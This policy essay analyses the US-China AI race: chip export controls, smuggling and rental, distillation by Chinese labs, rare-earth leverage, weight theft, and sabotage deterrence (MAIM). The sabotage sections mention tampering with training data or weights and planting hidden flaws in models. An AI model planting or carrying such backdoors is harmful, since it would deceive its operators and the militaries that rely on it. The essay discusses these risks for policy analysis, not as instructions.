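The same method can give the number that Qian could not get in Washington. To stop for a year and keep three months in reserve, the United States would need a catch-up time of 15 months. That requires a raw lead of about seven and a half months if diffusion supplies 80 percent of Chinese progress, and almost 11 months if it supplies half. Slowing to half speed requires a smaller lead. If diffusion supplies 80 percent, a six-month lead is enough for two years at half speed. If it supplies half, the same lead would last about 15 months before the catch-up time fell to three months and the United States had to speed up again.

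## Can the leader slow its rival down?

A government can extend its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. The United States has tried to slow China since October 2022, mainly by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that these export controls are primarily about AI, not semiconductors. By that standard, the controls succeed if they delay Chinese AI models, even if Chinese chips improve in the meantime.

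### Why Washington needs its allies

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs them in California, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. TSMC also needs American equipment, which gives Washington some power over it, because US export law can require a foreign factory that uses American technology to get a US licence before selling its chips to China.

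Other controls depend on foreign governments. Since 2019, at Washington's urging, the Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. But Chinese factories still run older ASML machines, which need regular servicing. If American toolmakers withdrew and Dutch and Japanese ones stayed, the Americans would lose business and the factories would keep working. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, recommends that governments close this gap.

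The leader's allies may not agree to help slow its rival. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises American plans that assume other governments will readily give up sovereignty in return for American technology.

US pressure has worked in at least one case. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits. China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned with AI risk. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

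### Four years of changing rules

The rules of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, a weaker version of its H100 that complied with the rules, as Gregory Allen of CSIS explained to the House science committee. Chinese developers could still train large models on the H800, so in October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped sales of the chip by dropping the interconnect test and limiting processing power alone, both per chip and per unit of chip area.

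Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed but faster memory. It is poor for training models and good for running them.

Chips were also reaching China through other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to close that route with its diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy freely. A second-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as many if it adopted matching controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that this tier included countries as different as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. For comparison, Huawei's data centre in Horinger alone holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. American cloud companies with government approval could build beyond the cap, and chips as weak as the H20 did not count towards it.

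President Trump withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. His administration said the rule would have burdened American firms and offended dozens of governments by putting them in a second tier.

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, complained that month in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that officials had taken months to act on evidence that the chip helped with reasoning models. In July the administration agreed to allow sales again. It was negotiating with Beijing, which had restricted rare-earth exports, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling weaker chips would get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

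The next dispute was over the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak speed. Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, urged a Senate subcommittee on 2 December not to allow its sale to China in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He said that people would later judge looser chip controls as harshly as the decision to let China into the World Trade Organization. Six days after his testimony, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and formal approval followed in January 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

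By late November 2026 policy had tightened again. Tom's Hardware reported that the Commerce Department had restricted how data centres could rent out chip capacity to Chinese companies, after a scandal involving Nvidia and the computing company Megaspeed.

Until early 2025, most changes to the chip export rules closed gaps that companies had found. The reversals under Trump had more to do with trade talks and sales. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that "every month counts" in the race with China, yet he pushed for looser limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. A government that believed every month counted would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips, so fear of China cannot be the only motive behind American policy.

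### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies still get a lot of American computing power. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits and that Nvidia sells mainly for gaming and design.

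Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's compute, by Epoch's median estimate. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Another smuggling network replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of them.

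80,000 Hours judges that renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to restricted chips, though it gives no total. American law long restricted the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew with suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers to train a model. They carried the training data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model.

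The early effects of the 2026 rental rules give some indication of how much this channel mattered. Bloomberg, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed its releases for lack of chips. Z.ai is only one company, though, and other Chinese developers have more chips in China than it does.

### How much does distillation help?

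Rivals can also copy American models by training their own on the outputs, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models. Helen Toner (2026) of Georgetown University, who reported these figures to the Senate Judiciary Committee, thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but that other factors matter at least as much. In September Anthropic raised its count to more than 180 million messages, which it said five Chinese companies had collected in five months, and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

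Distillation saves the follower an expensive stage of training. American companies teach their models new skills largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, published by Hindustan Times, reports that this and related techniques now take more than half of the companies' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the leader's successful answers and skip much of the trial and error. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. However, DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model, which a company copying a foreign rival lacks.

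The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts about 6.5 months from the 13-month American lead that its compute figures imply. According to ChinaTalk, the institute counts the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, converts the sixteenfold American compute advantage into months using the past relationship between compute and capability, and estimates the effect of distillation from evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments.

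A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The 6.5 months gained from distillation are therefore worth two doublings, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips.

This result is sensitive to the compute ratio. The table keeps the institute's conversion and an actual lead of 6.5 months, and attributes the whole difference to distillation:

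| American compute advantage | Lead expected from compute | Months left for distillation to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 5.9 months | None |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 |
| 32 times | 16.3 months | 9.8 |

The first row uses Parrack's estimate for one leading American laboratory against one Chinese laboratory. If that is the right comparison, compute alone explains the gap, and distillation may have contributed nothing. The institute used direct evidence as well as subtraction, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that this evidence is scarce. ChinaTalk still suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following, because distillation is only part of the advantage. Chinese laboratories can also wait a few months and buy the specialised training data that American companies paid a premium for.

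Several observers think people overrate distillation. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls it an excellent way to give a model its first reasoning skills but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) points out that even the White House memo accusing Chinese entities of industrial-scale copying conceded that the copies do not match the original's full performance. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined how the three companies in Anthropic's February report had used Anthropic's models, and judged the impact very mixed.

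The effect may also differ between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories copy because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the parent's other businesses. As evidence, it notes that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies copying. The later accusation against Alibaba weakens that evidence, though Alibaba might still manage better than a start-up if it lost access.

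American companies' current defences against distillation are a rough test of how much it helps China. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of bulk copying, and Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when its model refuses them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is worth 6.5 months and the defences hold, China's lag should grow towards 13 months as new American models appear. A lag that stayed near seven months would suggest the 6.5-month estimate was too high.

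A growing lag in this test could result from the defences or from Washington's tightening of the rules on rented chips at about the same time. Chinese companies may also get round the defences. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A coding model's actions also can't all be hidden from the developer using it, since many take place on the developer's own computer. Chinese laboratories can copy those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them, then check the resulting code by running it.

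A leader can also slow its rival somewhat by releasing its models later. ChinaTalk reasons that if American laboratories held each model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between them might change little or even widen. American companies would lose sales by waiting.

### Beijing turns down American chips

When Washington approved H200 chip sales to China in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying them to protect the country's own chip industry. Its reported rule that new state-funded data centres use only domestic chips serves the same purpose.

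Chinese developers clearly want American chips. They bought graphics cards and rented servers abroad while their government discouraged H200 orders. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's move to self-sufficiency. Beijing evidently shares that worry, since it intervened to discourage the orders.

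### Did the controls delay China or help its chipmakers?

The controls had hardly begun to affect DeepSeek by January 2025, so its success that month was weak evidence that they had failed, although it convinced many people. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that DeepSeek's parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the first rules. For a year after those rules, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800. In ChinaTalk, Heim adds that controls affect single training runs less than a whole industry. A company with too few chips can still concentrate them on one important model, but it has fewer left for experiments and customers.

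Critics argue that scarcity also pushes a rival to learn to do without American chips. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* takes this view and adds that controls designed to keep weapons from weaker states such as Iran and North Korea struggle to contain the world's second-largest economy. A former ByteDance researcher cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says the same shortage led some Chinese laboratories to turn to distillation.

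But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better methods faster than those with more, since finding them takes experiments, which require compute. And when a Chinese company publishes a more efficient method, American companies can use it too.

The effect on chipmaking is harder to measure, because China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. But the controls may have given Chinese chipmakers more customers. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, counts about four of Huawei's Ascend chips as equal to one Nvidia Blackwell. Few developers would accept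 needing four times as many chips if they could freely buy Blackwells.

The best evidence would come from comparing parts of the supply chain that were restricted at different times. SMIC still has no EUV machines seven years after the Dutch refusal, so that control has caused a long delay, and any boost it gave to Chinese development has not yet made up for it. Memory was restricted only in December 2024. If Chinese memory output now rises much faster than makers had planned before then, the controls probably sped it up. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would have provided another test, since a fall in Huawei's sales after Nvidia returned would have shown that the controls were protecting Huawei. Beijing's order prevented that test, but it suggests that officials expected Huawei to lose sales to Nvidia.

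The export controls have probably delayed Chinese AI for now while building demand for Chinese chips that will matter later. Whether this trade-off benefits Washington depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. AI Futures Project thinks that strictly enforcing the controls and extending them to key equipment and components could keep China from becoming self-sufficient in chips until the late 2030s. But it concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI does not start rapidly improving itself until the 2030s.

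### The case for tighter controls

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed off smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has left these channels open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. In formal models of racing, a larger lead also makes restraint easier.

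Chhabra argues that Washington should target chips because China has plenty of electricity and engineers, and Washington can do little about either. He calls chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The Institute for Progress's figures suggest that the lower end of Anthropic's range is attainable but the upper end is not. One study that the paper cites projects an elevenfold American advantage in compute if Washington tightens access. By the institute's conversion, that would give a lead of about 11 months, assuming no distillation. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170 to 1. Anthropic has a reason to expect a longer lead than this calculation gives, because extra compute also allows more experiments and better models help to build their successors. The strength of that effect is still unknown.

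The proposals on distillation are the hardest to put into law. Anthropic wants Congress to state that distillation attacks are illegal, but distillation itself is an ordinary technique. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that companies distil their own models into smaller ones and OpenAI sells customers tools for doing so. A law would have to separate these uses from copying through fraudulent accounts. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict it. Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors fell behind, which is a reason to want measurements from outside the company, although it also expects its defences to cost 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

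Preventing Chinese companies from distilling American models could also make them more original competitors. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that he thinks copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If he is right, American defences against distillation would force other Chinese companies to take the approach he chose. They would probably fall further behind at first, which would give the United States time that it would have to decide how to use.

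### The case for selling more

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from American Global Strategies, an advisory firm that draws on former senior officials, puts less weight on having the best model. It predicts that the winner will be the country whose chips, software and models the rest of the world adopts. It argues that broad controls encourage foreign companies to build supply chains without American parts, and that as Chinese substitutes improve, the controls hurt China less and America more. It says controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful, and recommends keeping only narrow ones on key chokepoints, with allied support where possible.

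This argument is strongest against measures like the diffusion rule. A country that cannot buy enough American chips has a reason to look for another supplier, even if it had no plan to help China. For now it would find little supply, because Huawei will produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese customers want most of that. American companies are not losing many sales either, because other customers will buy the chips that do not go to China. Amazon, for example, says it will not have enough computing capacity to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. Both replies will weaken if Chinese output grows and the global shortage ends.

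Nvidia makes a similar case about China itself. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the company has lost its Chinese market because of the controls, and that selling more chips there would keep Chinese developers on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but the argument has some merit, because software written for Nvidia's chips is hard to move to other chips. DeepSeek's switch to Huawei's system is an example of the loss Huang warns about.

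Chhabra replies that Beijing will never accept such dependence and would use American chips only until Chinese ones were ready. The H200 episode supports him so far, since Washington offered a chip far better than the H20 and Beijing told its companies to wait. Nvidia's argument could still apply to the companies, which clearly want its chips, but Beijing decides whether they can buy them.

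## What can a rival do to a leader that pulls away?

A larger lead would let the United States slow down for longer, but it would also give China more reason to act before the lead became permanent. Chinese leaders would have most reason to fear a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

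Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive advantage, because the leader would have to survive retaliation with losses it could accept. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, and might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. But a rival that waits to find out whether the leader can disarm it may by then be too weak to respond. It could therefore act before it knows, with anything from trade pressure to war.

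### Rare earths and magnets

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford briefly stopped production at a plant in Chicago. After talks in London that June, China promised to approve more licences, and the United States lifted limits on chip-design software that it had imposed in May. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also linked the resumption of Nvidia's H20 chip sales in China to the magnet deal.

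In October 2025 China went further, announcing that even goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It also said it would review sales for advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the licences it had introduced in April. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

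The two governments have since extended the truce by two months, to about 10 January 2027, according to Mint. At their September 2026 summit, they also extended the results of the Kuala Lumpur talks, where negotiators had prepared the 2025 truce. The October rules are therefore presumably still suspended.

China therefore got real concessions, including some on chips. These helped Chinese developers catch up but did not slow American ones, whose share of the world's new compute kept rising. China's leverage may also weaken with use, because each restriction gives the United States a reason to find other suppliers, just as American chip restrictions do for China. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so China's leverage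 remains strong for now.

### Stealing the leader's models

A rival can also try to steal the leader's work. The most valuable target would be a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the finished model. Stealing them would give the rival the model itself, not just the imitation of its answers that distillation produces.

The best-known cases of theft involve designs and methods. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied more than a thousand files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, but did not reach the systems that hold its models. OpenAI believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. Neither case shows a state stealing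 a frontier model. A skilled intelligence service might steal one without the victim noticing, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that no state has done so.

Several writers believe a rival could easily steal the leader's models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax", though they document no theft. Rendall and colleagues report a view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Delaney objects that China may have too few chips to compete even with the same models. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the number of copies a country can run will matter as much as their quality. China has about a seventh of the American compute, so it could then catch up by stealing models and still fall behind again.

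Theft may also make war less likely. Delaney points out that China would have no need to attack American AI projects if it could keep stealing from them. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if they lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting the projects behind them. Better security could therefore protect a lead but make rivals more desperate. A leader still has good reason to guard its models, since terrorists could steal them too, but if it closes off espionage, it has more reason to reassure its rivals in other ways.

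### The threat of sabotage

A rival that cannot catch up could try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, and they think this prospect will deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

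Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses it in a simple formula. Suppose a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D, and the attempt itself costs I either way. Attacking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize worth more than about 12, while an attacker with a 10 percent chance needs one worth more than 910. An arsenal that can survive a first strike therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to AGI could not strike back, so waiting is no longer safe for that state.

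MAIM avoids this problem by relying on attacks before the AI is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this makes it quite unlike MAD, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM works only if the rival can see the dangerous project, can damage it badly enough, and would rather risk a wider conflict than let it succeed.

### Can the rival see the project?

Large data centres are easy to spot from space, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would let a rival spy on most AI companies. They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people.

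The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to advanced AI, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a foreign government could tell when this begins. It observes that AI takes over research gradually, so a leader could move towards full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers cannot predict how good their next model will be. A state could demand inspections, but MIRI argues that to get them it would have to threaten sabotage over activity it cannot yet see. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford, who co-wrote another critique with Delaney, contrasts this gradual change with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear trigger.

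Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to react. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "enough", and nobody has brought down the American power grid. This answers only part of MIRI's objection, because the spread of automation inside a laboratory, unlike a blackout, may look like ordinary business until very late. Inspections would help, but a leader would have to agree to them.

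### Can it do enough damage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists the attacks a rival could make, in order of escalation. The rival could begin with spying, then secretly tamper with training data or weights, then launch open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems. After that it could fire missiles at data centres and, finally, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer some protection, but it would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

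Iran has already attacked data centres by force. On 1 March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). The attack took two of the region's three groups of data centres offline, and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes significant disruption to financial and other services in the area. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. The strikes show that data centres are fragile, but they are weaker evidence that China would hit one in Texas, because Iran was already under American and Israeli attack and its targets were outside the United States.

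MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

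However, a delay may be all a follower needs. In Gan's model, a six-month stop can erase most of a leader's six-month lead. But the leader can regain most of what it lost once it returns to full speed, so China would have to keep attacking and risk war each time. Delaney suggests a subtler method, in which China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or just claim to have done so, and the American military might then be afraid to use them.

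### Would it risk a war?

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a rival would take the risk because it loses either way. If the leader keeps control of a superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may destroy everyone.

Delaney lists several reasons why a Chinese government might hold back from attacking. It could fear American retaliation, or it might expect to catch up anyway. He also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Attacks on civilian data centres would also go far beyond what the two countries now accept from each other, though cyberattacks would not. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms adapt, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

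In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American policy institute, question whether the threat would deter even if Beijing meant it. They argue that a leader that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project the rival destroys, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still make the leader spend money on protection and avoid the most alarming kinds of research. The two losses are also less equal than the RAND researchers suggest. A leader that stops capability research can still use its chips to serve customers or improve safety, while a missile strike could destroy the chips as well.

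Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one person's judgements, but they illustrate how an argument can probably fail even when each step is fairly plausible.

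### Promising not to use the advantage

A leader could also try to make its rival less afraid. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not threaten their survival even if it had the power to. They think this would serve American interests, because a preventive war would badly harm the United States even if it won.

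In one model of preventive war, attacking the leader would do the rival harm c, and being dominated by the leader would do it greater harm, V. The rival therefore does better to attack if it thinks the probability of domination is above c/V. If domination would be five times as bad as war, that threshold is 20 percent. A rival certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage would then attack unless it thought the chance of the United States using that advantage to dominate it was below 20 percent. If the rival instead sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, the probability of the United States having the advantage is 30 percent. The rival would then attack only if it thought the United States more than 67 percent likely to use it. Modest reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent an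 attack while the technology remains uncertain.

Patell and Guest examine a wide range of measures:

| Measure | How it might reassure | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage the leader's reputation | A dominant state may no longer need a good reputation |
| Costly gestures now | They suggest the leader is sincere | An aggressive leader would pay too, to avoid a war before it was ready |
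| AI that refuses to help attack other states | The leader would lose its means of attack | Refusals are unreliable, and the leader may have secret models |
| Chips kept in a third country | The host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its word | The leader might take them back by force |
| Weapons that work only in self-defence | They could not carry out a first strike | The leader could deceive their sensors or keep other weapons |

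Two problems affect nearly all of these. The gains from dominating the world might exceed any penalty the United States would agree to today, particularly if AI had made it so rich that the penalty looked small. Intentions can also change. A Chinese government might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change either of them.

Only modest measures will be available soon. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over a first strike, but it has not passed any of the recent bills to strengthen its war powers. One of those bills covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI-designed weapons. New rules for such weapons could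 even alarm a rival by suggesting that the weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. They also note that reassurance may only have to last until the rival catches up, which is easier if the lead is measured in months.

Other RAND papers propose strategies that rely less on trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only while AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to avoid fortifying their data centres.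 They also warn that a rival could see fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### How much do these threats limit a leader?

Of these tools, only rare earths have clearly changed American policy, and the changes concerned trade and chip sales. There is little sign that fear of sabotage has slowed American AI development. American companies are still building huge data centres that are impossible to hide and hard to defend, and Trump says he fears that China will win the race, which is a reason to go faster.

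The threat may be weak because the lead is small. A government that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to start a war, and theft or trade pressure would harm it much less. That would change if AI began to improve itself quickly, or if the United States achieved the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Such a lead would give the United States more room to slow down, and Chinese leaders would watch to see whether it did. If it used the lead to race further ahead, they would have stronger grounds for sabotage and less time to decide on it.

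## How much do the two governments control AI development at home?

A president who wanted to use the American lead to slow down would need private companies to cooperate, because they train nearly all the frontier models. Most of China's leading laboratories are private too, though Beijing has more ways to direct them.

### Two national plans

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres, and selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, American hopes for economic growth now depend on frontier AI soon raising productivity a great deal.

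A month later China's cabinet, the State Council, launched "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the economy. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The current five-year plan also heavily emphasises robots. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world, is also a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund.

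The two governments' plans overlap more than their reputations suggest. The Action Plan has sections on adoption and manufacturing, and Beijing is spending heavily on chips that could train frontier models. Neither government automatically gets what it asks for. The Action Plan encourages American companies to release open-weight models, but Chan says they have little commercial reason to release strong ones, and most of the best American models remain closed.

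China's emphasis on adoption has not yet given it a clear lead in AI use. CSIS compares three surveys with conflicting results. In 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. A 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found the two regions nearly level, at 56 and 57 percent. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 15 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26 percent in the United States. China has five times as many factory robots as the United States, but it already had that lead before AI+ began.

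### Did China choose its course?

Chan attributes China's direction to policymakers' priorities and to a shortage of compute and capital. He does not say which matters more, but his evidence suggests that this varies across parts of the strategy.

Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency "largely out of necessity", as he puts it. Many of their models use only some parameters for each piece of text, which reduces computing. DeepSeek has also found a way for a model to relate each piece of text to the rest with less computing, and Z.ai has adopted it. Alibaba and Moonshot store each number in their models in only four bits, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. American companies use similar methods, but they can also afford more chips.

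Chan traces Beijing's interest in AI adoption to a national AI plan from 2017, five years before Washington restricted chip sales. Robotics also suits China, which has the factories and the suppliers of batteries, motors and sensors. Beijing would probably have backed both adoption and robotics even with plenty of Nvidia chips.

China's chip programme is partly a reaction to American restrictions on Huawei and on AI chips. The programme began before the restrictions, but Chan says they turned it into an urgent national effort. China's current five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome them.

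Some Chinese companies do aim at AGI, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Chan. Limited resources probably hold these companies back more than government policy does. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If chips became plentiful and these companies used them for much larger training runs without objection from Beijing, that would be good evidence that China's interest in AGI had been modest because its resources were limited.

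### What makes it hard for Washington to slow down

American developers have already committed very large sums. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years. The paper concludes that investors will not let the companies slow down.

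AI companies can still earn money from chips they move from capability research to serving customers. Investors' expectations for future models are a harder obstacle to slowing down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and describes a potential market of $30 trillion. A company valued on that prospect cannot easily tell new shareholders that better models will arrive late. Karpf thinks the concern expressed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is genuine, but notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the sale.

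The wider economy depends on the same spending. According to The Korea Times, the China Finance 40 Forum team expects investment by American cloud companies to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US growth in 2026, while AI investment adds less than 0.4 points in China. CSIS calculates that without information-processing equipment and software, the US economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025.

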